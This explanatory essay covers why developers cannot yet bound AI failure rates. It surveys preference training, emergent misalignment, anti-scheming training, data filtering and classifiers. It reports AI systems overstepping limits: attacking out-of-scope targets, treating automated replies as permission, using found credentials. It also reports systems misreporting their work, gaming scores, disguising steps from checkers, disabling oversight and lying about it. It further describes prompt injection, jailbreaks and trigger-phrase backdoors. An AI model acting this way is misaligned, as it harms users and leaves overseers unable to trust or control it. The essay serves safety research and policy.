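# Why AI developers cannot yet reliably prevent unwanted behaviour, and what this means for regulation

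## What developers cannot yet do, and who says so

A language model is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language and can also write code, search the web or operate other software. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The companies that build these systems want them to avoid certain behaviour, such as inventing court rulings, passing on private data, breaking into computers or helping people make weapons, but the systems sometimes do these things anyway.

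Unwanted behaviour is anything an AI system does that its developer intended it not to do, whether a user or an outsider prompted it or it happened unprompted. The failure rate of an unwanted behaviour is the share of uses in which it occurs. A developer reliably prevents the behaviour if its failure rate stays below a stated level in all conditions of use, including when someone is trying to raise it. Developers have lowered failure rates, but they cannot yet promise a particular rate before they release a system.

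### How developers make a language model

Most software follows instructions that programmers wrote. When a payroll program gets a deduction wrong, someone can find the faulty line and correct it. A language model's answers come instead from a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, with no equivalent line to correct. The strengths of the connections between these units, called weights, determine how the model responds to a given text. The largest models have trillions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

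Training sets the network's weights. In pre-training, developers feed the network a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and have it predict the next word. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve similar predictions. According to Bengio and colleagues, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues any kind of text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, a comment that the question is silly, or text that doesn't address the question.

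The next stage, post-training, shapes how the model responds and acts. Developers train the model on examples of the answers they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores come from people who rate answers or, in mathematics and programming, from software that checks them. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specifications. Then they build the model into a product, often with filters around it. If they also give it tools for carrying out multi-step tasks, such as a browser or a terminal, the result is an agent.

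Developers choose the examples and the scoring, but they do not write the behaviour itself, which depends on the weights that training produces. Because the score is only a stand-in for what developers want, a system can score well in training and still behave in ways they do not want. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made systems better at convincing human raters that they were right, without making them right more often. In another experiment, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place. Collecting the coin and going to that place had earned identical scores throughout training, so the scores could not distinguish between the two behaviours.

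Developers cannot read a model's weights and tell what it has learned. A model spreads information across many units, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Existing tools for interpreting models rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who misuse them. So when developers find an unwanted behaviour, they train the model further or add safeguards around it, but they cannot be sure the fix will work on inputs unlike those used to develop it.

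### Russell's diagnosis

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, made this lack of understanding central to his statement to the US Senate's AI forum on 6 December 2023. Russell writes in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) that for most of the history of AI, researchers broke intelligent behaviour into components, described each one mathematically, and could usually predict whether a design change would help. Deep learning, the training of large layered networks, replaced that practice with systems that work on principles nobody knows. Russell calls these systems black boxes, but adds that engineers can look inside them and cannot understand what they find.

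An older worry in AI is that a machine will pursue a badly specified objective. Russell thinks the problem is worse with language models, because developers train them to imitate people and never give them a specific objective. People write to persuade, to sell and to win arguments, so a system that imitates them well may acquire similar goals, and its developer cannot determine what those goals are or when something might activate them. This is an inference, and Russell offers no measurements to support it. His point about opacity has firmer support, since Bengio and colleagues reach the same view from a wide survey of research. However, Russell was one of their senior advisers, so the two sources are not wholly independent. Russell concludes that developers should have to demonstrate safety before release.

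Russell was blunter in the summer of 2024: "I don't know how you stop these things from misbehaving." He was speaking at a breakfast in Paris held ahead of an international summit by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. The institute's transcript, *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1*, is by the event's host, Bello (2024). Russell was explaining why he had little faith in voluntary testing standards. He said that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 at length, and users then got it to do the things its training was meant to rule out. He argued that nobody could expect to stop a system from doing something without knowing how the system does it.

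Earlier in the same talk, Russell had described post-training as the step that removes bad behaviour, so the sentence is not a claim that nothing works, though it can sound like one out of context. He complained that companies could not offer a quantitative guarantee. He compared them to breeders of enormous passenger-carrying birds who ask the aviation regulator for a licence while the birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean.

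One of the examples he gave that morning concerns an early system and tells us little about current ones. Soon after ChatGPT came out, a colleague asked it whether an elephant or a cat was bigger and got the right answer, but when he asked which was not bigger, it replied that neither was bigger than the other. His example of programs that play the board game Go deserves more weight. They rate far above the best human players, yet amateurs can regularly beat them because the programs fail to recognise certain groups of stones. Ordinary play had not revealed this gross failure, even though an opponent could bring it about at will.

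Russell has not softened his view since. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called training language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who sat on the same panel, did not expect catastrophe within five years, but she wanted more work on understanding the systems' vulnerabilities. They disagreed mainly about how soon the failures could become disastrous.

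### Four claims that people run together

"Developers cannot stop their systems from misbehaving" can mean any of four things:

- Developers cannot reduce unwanted behaviour.
- Developers cannot eliminate it.
- Developers cannot bound its rate, that is, establish a level that the failure rate will not exceed.
- Developers cannot show such a bound to anyone else.

Developers can reduce unwanted behaviour. Bengio and colleagues find that fabricated statements and many other kinds of failure became less likely during 2025, and that many leading models now resist most known tricks for extracting forbidden answers.

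Developers cannot eliminate unwanted behaviour in current AI systems. Bengio and colleagues write that developers still cannot fully prevent even well-known and overtly harmful outputs, such as instructions for committing crimes. But hardly any technology is completely free of failures. Aircraft sometimes crash, and regulators still license them because manufacturers can say with some confidence how rarely a critical part will fail.

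So the inability to bound the rate matters more, and the reason is scale. Suppose that a system shows some unwanted behaviour once in a million uses, which would be an excellent record for a human professional. Suppose also that people use the system a billion times a day. The expected number of failures is

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 a day,

or 365,000 a year. To bring that down to one a day, the developer would need a rate of one in a billion. Whether a thousand failures a day is tolerable depends on the behaviour. A thousand wrong dates would trouble few people, while a thousand usable answers to would-be poisoners would be a disaster. A developer who knows only that failures are "rare" cannot tell which side of an acceptable limit the system is on.

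Developers mostly lack that knowledge at present. Systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues find that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Most of AI companies' published safety frameworks do not even set a numerical limit on risk.

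In New Delhi, Russell tried to quantify this contrast. He said that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in ten million a year, while AI companies speak of a 10–20% risk of human extinction and some of their engineers privately speak of 60–70%. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", but the figures that Mint reports give a ratio of between one million and seven million. Correcting the arithmetic does not help much, because the comparison needs a measured rate that nobody has. The nuclear figure is a requirement that engineers can analyse a design against, while the extinction figures are personal guesses.

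Even if a company had worked out a sound bound for itself, it would still have difficulty showing this to others. A regulator or customer would need to check the evidence, and much of it is out of their reach. Developers usually disclose little about their training data, and they hold the results of their internal tests. Repeating the work from scratch would cost an outside laboratory hundreds of millions of dollars. No standard external audits check whether companies keep to their own safety frameworks.

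### Where unwanted behaviour comes from

Failure rates also depend on what sets the behaviour off, and there are four origins.

A user may ask for something the developer has forbidden. Bengio and colleagues report that one recent project gathered more than 60,000 successful attempts to make leading models break their developers' rules on acceptable behaviour.

An outsider may plant an instruction in material the system reads for a user, such as a web page or a picture. In Paris, Russell described how an image his group had altered made a model send a copy of the user's next message to an outside email address.

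An AI system may misbehave without anyone asking it to. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that in 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, meaning that it consistently pursued something its developer or user did not intend.

The remaining source of unwanted behaviour is simple error. Models have given lawyers precedents that do not exist. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

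The boundaries between types of unwanted behaviour are not sharp. Russell argued in an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR (*TI pioneer*) that reinforcement learning has trained chatbots to please, so they give the answer a user expects even when it is false. On that view, some errors result from how answers are scored in training. Much of the published evidence about systems acting on their own initiative comes from contrived laboratory tests. In one test, models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so, partly because researchers had given them a goal to achieve "at all costs".

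The average failure rate in ordinary use is a meaningful measure of accidental errors, but a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because an attacker chooses the input and can try again. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A system that rarely fails in ordinary use can therefore still be unreliable against a persistent attacker.

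### The overall judgement on safeguards

A safeguard is any measure, inside or around a model, meant to prevent or limit unwanted behaviour. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, judge existing safeguards useful but imperfect. Safeguards can prevent many unintentional harms, but they are least effective against people who design inputs to defeat them. No combination of methods yet provides the reliability that critical domains require.

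The clearest improvement is in resistance to attack. For major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of planted-instruction attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell over time but remained relatively high. The developers reported these figures themselves, from tests run shortly after each release, so the figures provide little evidence about attacks devised later. Companies also now layer their defences more often, combining a safety-trained model with filters on its inputs and outputs, so that an attacker has to get past all of them.

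Developers have made slow progress in improving models' worst-case behaviour. When they train a model against known attacks, attackers find new ones, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a game of cat and mouse. They see fundamental limits to safeguarding open-weight models, whose parameters are public, because anyone can download and alter a copy and the developer cannot recall it.

Testing models before release became harder over the same period. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and may behave differently in each. They also more often find loopholes that earn a good score without doing the task. A low failure rate in testing is therefore weaker evidence that a model will behave well after release than it was when models could not tell tests from real use.

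## Training a model to refrain

Developers first try to prevent unwanted behaviour in post-training, where they can change what a model tends to do before adding any filter. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, relies heavily on this stage, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy. In the safety report on its GPT-6 Astra model, which came out in September 2026, the company called the model's underlying alignment its "main lever" for avoiding harm from misalignment and described monitoring of the model's reasoning as an additional layer.

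### Learning from human preferences

People can usually say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, turns these comparisons into a score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

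About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request from best to worst. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings. A reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a number, r. Developers usually fit it on the assumption that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

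P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, each wins half of their comparisons. An answer that scores 5 points lower than the other wins fewer than 1 comparison in 100.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to many requests and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights to raise this quantity:

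expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The expected reward is the average score of the model's answers. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved since this step began. For a given request, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and p(y) the probability after training. The divergence is the sum of p(y) log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over all possible answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model becomes more likely to give answers that the starting model would rarely have given. The developer chooses β, which sets how heavily the divergence counts against the expected reward. Without the divergence term, training could push the model towards strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

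The training reduced unwanted behaviour but did not eliminate it. In tasks where the answer should rest only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it was built from. When the request included an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3.

### Why the behaviour becomes rare but does not disappear

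The formula itself explains why some of the behaviour remains. For a single request, the quantity that training raises is

Σ p(y) [r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y))]

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

−β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / (p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)) )

The terms p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) do not generally add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each of them by their sum, Z, produces a proper distribution, p*:

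p*(y) = p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity then becomes

β log Z − β × (divergence of p from p*)

Training cannot change the first term, because Z depends only on the starting model and the rewards. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best possible result of training is therefore p*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) built *Direct Preference Optimization* on this result, a now popular method that adjusts a model directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

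So in the ideal trained model, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. A very low reward makes the multiplier tiny, but no finite reward makes it zero.

Suppose that a model shows some unwanted behaviour in 1% of its answers. The reward model scores those answers −5 and all others 0, and β is 0.5. The multiplier is e^(−10), or about 0.000045, and the new probability is

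(0.01 × 0.000045) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.000045) ≈ 0.00000046

or about 5 in 10 million. Training has made the behaviour more than 20,000 times rarer. In a system with a billion uses a day, it would still occur about 460 times a day.

A developer could lower the figure by reducing β. At 0.25, the same penalty would bring the rate down to about 2 in 100 billion. In theory, any rate above zero is achievable. But a smaller β also loosens the tie to the starting model, so the reward model's mistakes have more effect and soon matter more than the size of the penalty. If the reward model fails to recognise one in a thousand instances of the behaviour and scores them 0, like harmless answers, training does not reduce those instances. The overall failure rate is then about 1 in 100,000, more than 20 times the original figure, and no increase in the penalty on the other instances will lower it much.

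The starting probability also varies with the request. One per cent might be the average for ordinary use, but someone may find a request to which the starting model would have responded with the unwanted behaviour half the time. The same penalty would then leave a rate of about 1 in 22,000, roughly a hundred times the rate it leaves when the starting probability is one per cent.

Real training does not reach the ideal result. The algorithm learns from answers that the model writes during training. Once a behaviour occurs in only 5 of every 10 million answers, a sample of 100,000 will probably contain no example of it to penalise. Training also cannot adjust each answer separately, because a change in the weights that makes one answer less likely affects many others, including answers to requests that the developer never tried.

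### Written principles and reasoning about rules

In preference training, raters' choices set the standard of good behaviour, and different raters may apply different standards. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed writing the standard down. In its method, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer against a principle from a short list, and rewrites it. The researchers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices replace human comparisons about harm in training the reward model.

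The approach spares people from reading large amounts of harmful text, and a developer can revise the standard by editing a sentence. The optimisation works as before, but a model now assigns the score by interpreting a principle. The arithmetic above therefore still applies, and the scorer still misses some instances of the unwanted behaviour.

Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) of OpenAI went further in *Deliberative Alignment* and trained models on the rules themselves. Their method is for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers first give a model the relevant safety rules and have it work out how they apply to a request. A second model, also given the rules, grades the reasoning and the answer, and the researchers keep the examples with good grades. They then remove the rules from the requests and train the model on the remaining requests, reasoning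 and answers, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without seeing them. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using a grader with access to the rules to score its answers.

Developers hope that a model which can reason from a rule will handle requests that resemble nothing in its training. Guan and colleagues found encouraging evidence that their models resisted more attacks than earlier OpenAI models and also refused fewer harmless requests, two goals that developers often have to trade against each other. Still, a model can misapply a rule, the grader can miss the mistake, and the rules cover only what their writers thought of.

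### A score that stands in for the goal

All these methods raise a score that stands in for what the developer wants. Researchers call a mismatch between the two reward misspecification.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its judgements, then optimised language models against the proxies. Both scores rose at first. As the language model moved further from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and then fell. The fall came later with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more comparisons.

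A developer who watched only the small model's score would have seen steady improvement throughout. In this experiment, the gold model's score showed the decline. In practice, developers can collect fresh human ratings, but a behaviour that raters cannot detect will not lower their ratings.

An agent's score often depends on whether it finished its task. The agent may then earn a high score by using a method the developer would have forbidden, or by passing the check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Nothing in the training data distinguishes these successes from legitimate ones, so the algorithm reinforces both.

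### Training that spreads beyond its subject

A correct score would not determine how the model behaves in other situations. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an example. The researchers further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and receives code with security flaws that the answer does not mention. None of the examples contained anything about people, politics or AI.

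The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving harmful advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of 48 questions, which the researchers had fixed before they ran the test, the rate was about 6%. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how widespread the effect is, since the researchers had picked the eight questions partly to show it.

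In control experiments, a model trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example requested it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. One explanation is that the original examples strengthened a general tendency to act against the user, which the classroom examples did not do because the user had asked for insecure code.

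In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about half of the main questions when the phrase was present, and to fewer than 1 in 1,000 when it was absent. A tester who did not know the phrase would have seen almost no misaligned answers.

Later work has not made the effect easy to predict. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. They tried different learning schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well and stay better aligned elsewhere, but found no strong examples. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This might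 one day help developers predict where misalignment will appear. For now, it suggests that the outcome depends partly on what the model had already learned, which developers cannot read from the weights.

Betley and colleagues chose harmful examples that no careful developer would deliberately use to train a product. But developers often train models on narrow tasks, and some of their data contain errors or reward the wrong thing. The experiments show that a flaw in one part of the data can change a model's behaviour in areas where developers would not think to check. The experiments do not show how often this happens in commercial training.

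### Training against failures that researchers can measure

Good behaviour can also spread. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The study examined training against scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason from a short set of principles that rule out covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task.

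The researchers then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training material and included more than 180 environments. The share of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, a reduction of about thirtyfold in each model. This is strong evidence that training on principles can carry over to new situations.

The remaining 0.4% is 1 in 250. The researchers had built the tests to provoke covert actions, so ordinary use would probably produce fewer. But some of the remaining cases were serious, and further searching revealed more misbehaviour. The models also sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which the researchers found reduced covert actions. They could not rule out that this accounted for part of the improvement.

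An experiment published in August 2026 covered more kinds of failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 design the training. They chose ten failures, including deception, invented claims, privacy violations and sycophancy, which means giving way to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

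The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. To check that a method had changed the behaviour itself, they hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. The leading method beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and, in nearly all cases, in simulated conversations designed to bring out the bad behaviour.

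For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues had paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because only they could revise their methods, and because their best method came from roughly 150 scored attempts, while the researchers had only a handful of ideas.

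Training can reduce a failure without removing it. In two of the runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect score. In a test closer to commercial practice, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to avoid all ten failures at once. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on a simulated audit. The version that Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%.

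Testing on a range of benchmarks mattered because when the agents worked to improve the score on only one, the improvement did not carry over to others. This is the problem of the stand-in score again. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that random variation would bring a better score. In others, they built training data to imitate the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden step so that the program checking their plans would not detect it. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts.

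The procedure works only if someone has already noticed a failure and built a test for it. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or very rare failure has no benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve. They also did not test whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which commercial models often undergo. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried about the parts of safety research that people find hard to check. Automated work there could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents spot. A developer would then be wrongly confident of having succeeded, which is worse than knowing that it had not found a solution. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this danger by choosing problems with measurable answers, so we can infer little from their success about problems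 whose answers are harder to check.

### Training agents to stay within their task

Whether an agent's action is wanted often depends on what the user has authorised. A security tester, for example, may attack only the machines on a client's list, though attacking others would involve the same techniques. Training therefore has to make the action depend on permission, rather than simply make it rare.

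The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 28 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra broke such limits more often than earlier OpenAI models. In AISI's simulated security tests, Astra carried out complete supply chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's programs depend on, against targets outside the scope of the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet when AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

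Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It had apparently learned to ask, but not always to wait for a real answer. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the rates describe the trained model without the released product's external safeguards. They also depend on both willingness and skill, because a model must be able to complete an attack to be counted. GPT-5.5's clean record may therefore partly reflect weaker ability. AISI thought the main limitation was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI judged it possible that Astra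 would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

Another simulation ranked the two newer models the other way round. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, reports 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 simulated tasks, or about 1 in 1,600, compared with 73 for its predecessor, Sol. Astra's flagged actions included getting around a safeguard on a live system and using a credential it had found to read private messages. It also searched for credentials more often than Sol. In AISI's narrower test, Astra's failure rate was more than four times higher than Sol's. Both results can be true, because a model can fail rarely across a broad range of tasks and still fail often on the few where a particular failure is likely.

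Training did improve other behaviour. OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust than Sol to jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model break its rules) and attributes this partly to new training techniques. But making a model more resistant to hostile users does not guarantee that it will better respect the limits of a task.

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI scrapped before release, shows how an agent's ability to finish complex tasks can conflict with its ability to stay within the user's limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at the first and worse at the second. It less often stopped before finishing a task, a fault OpenAI calls "laziness", but it also went ahead without permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release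 over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off in anything to do with safety and alignment.

The preference formula offers one possible explanation. A reward for finishing a task makes every action that helps to finish it more likely, including unauthorised shortcuts, unless the scorer recognises and penalises them. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions and apply more reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour.

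Internal testing found the problem before the public had access, and OpenAI shelved the model, which is evidence that such testing is useful. However, the new model behaved worse than the earlier one in ways the company had not intended, even though OpenAI had the earlier model, its training methods and a clear interest in a release. This is a reason not to assume that each version will behave at least as well as the last. The press reports give no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short.

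A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's assessment that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI also found that the new model was less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted what it refuses. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the AI companies, thinks that similar scores mean alignment has worsened, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone cannot show whether he is right.

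OpenAI now leaves customers to set some of the limits on what its model does without asking. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* summarises the company's guide for the new model, which advises customers to spell out which decisions need the user's input. Under the suggested instructions, the model should proceed on reasonable, reversible assumptions but check with the user before doing anything destructive or irreversible. Clear instructions give the model a rule, but whether it follows the rule every time still depends on its training.

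## Removing dangerous knowledge and filtering inputs and outputs

A model that has learned to refuse a request usually still has the knowledge to answer it. Developers therefore also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, and they use separate models, called classifiers, to label requests and answers as allowed or not allowed. Most research on these two safeguards concerns requests for help with biological or chemical weapons, where a few good answers could do great harm.

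### Keeping knowledge out

Data filtering means removing documents on a dangerous subject from the training text before pre-training begins. Unlearning means training a model on the unfiltered text and later training it further to remove some of what it learned. Unlearning costs much less because it works on a finished model, whereas filtering requires training a new one.

However, unlearning usually seems to suppress knowledge without erasing it from the model's weights, so a little more training brings it back. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*, cites research in which retraining on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

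In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering lasts longer. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Some models learned from all the text and others from a version without documents related to biological threats. They then tested the models on facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but tend to accompany dangerous knowledge.

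The filter was a simple program that searched every document for terms on a list, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms, and the researchers kept them without further checks. The strictest version removed all the rest, about 8% of the documents in the main training set and 9% of those in the last stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents from the last stage and kept those it rated harmless, which reduced the share removed there to about 5%. This two-step filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

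The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. Their knowledge of the filtered subject was harder to measure, because a model can beat chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. On the public four-choice test that the researchers started from, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that scored each answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

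The researchers tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the leading defences added after pre-training. Retraining on general encyclopaedia articles also quickly undid those later defences, but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This matters because companies often retrain models for innocent purposes and could remove a safeguard by accident.

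Durable removal of dangerous knowledge is most valuable in open-weight models. Anyone can run a copy of such a model without classifiers or train away its refusals, so protection has to come from the knowledge being absent.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 training steps many, since anyone able to run 100 can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect attackers to have more trouble obtaining good training text. The harmless research datasets and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. It is still unknown how good the text would have to be.

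Filtering has proved less durable in biological models, which learn from sequences of proteins or DNA. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect people, and largely kept their performance on other proteins. Strict filtering worked better in larger models. But retraining on the missing virus families restored the lost performance, and required only about $80 of computing even for the largest models. AISI similarly concluded in October 2026 that filtering was effective and selective in protein models but "not necessarily durable".

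Other work on biological models supports this. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a joint study that found harmful knowledge may persist inside a filtered model and that common techniques can recover it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model if the missing data are public. Nobody has yet explained why filtering lasted so much longer in the language models in O'Brien's experiment. The models, the data and the tests all differed, so developers cannot assume that filtering that lasts in one kind of model will last in another.

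Filtering training data also cannot stop a model from using information that someone supplies later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models performed well, much like the unfiltered ones, when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An agent that can search the web may therefore find what its training left out. This weakness is less serious because a person with the same search tool could find the page without the model. A company that hosts a model could also use it to give vetted scientists access to a restricted library while withholding that library from everyone else.

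Some defences added after pre-training did make the models worse at using supplied passages. Combining these defences with filtering gave better overall protection against the attacks than either did alone, but no combination withstood every attack tested.

Filtering training data works better for removing precise facts than general skills. Facts about one group of pathogens appear in a small share of documents, which a developer can find and remove. Programming ability comes from a much wider range of text. Engineers and hackers use the same ability, so removing it would also remove much of what customers pay for.

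Dispositions, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, are even harder to filter out because they require no specialist knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic text from the training data and found that, after safety training, the models were sometimes less resistant to attack than models trained on that text. They suggested that a model may need some familiarity with bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is true of dispositions but not of precise facts. If they are right, filtering offers little protection against deception, or against agents that exceed their permissions, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulations.

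### Checking requests and answers

The companies with the most capable language models rely mainly on filtering at the time of use. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards, mostly of this kind, in 95% of frontier language models, but in only 1.4% of the other biological AI models it surveyed.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by Anthropic that checks both requests and answers. An input classifier first scores how likely a request is to be harmful, and the system refuses if the score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the model begins its answer, and after every token an output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If that estimate exceeds a separate threshold, the system stops the answer. The system doesn't need the whole text to run this check, so users can read the answer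 as the model produces it.

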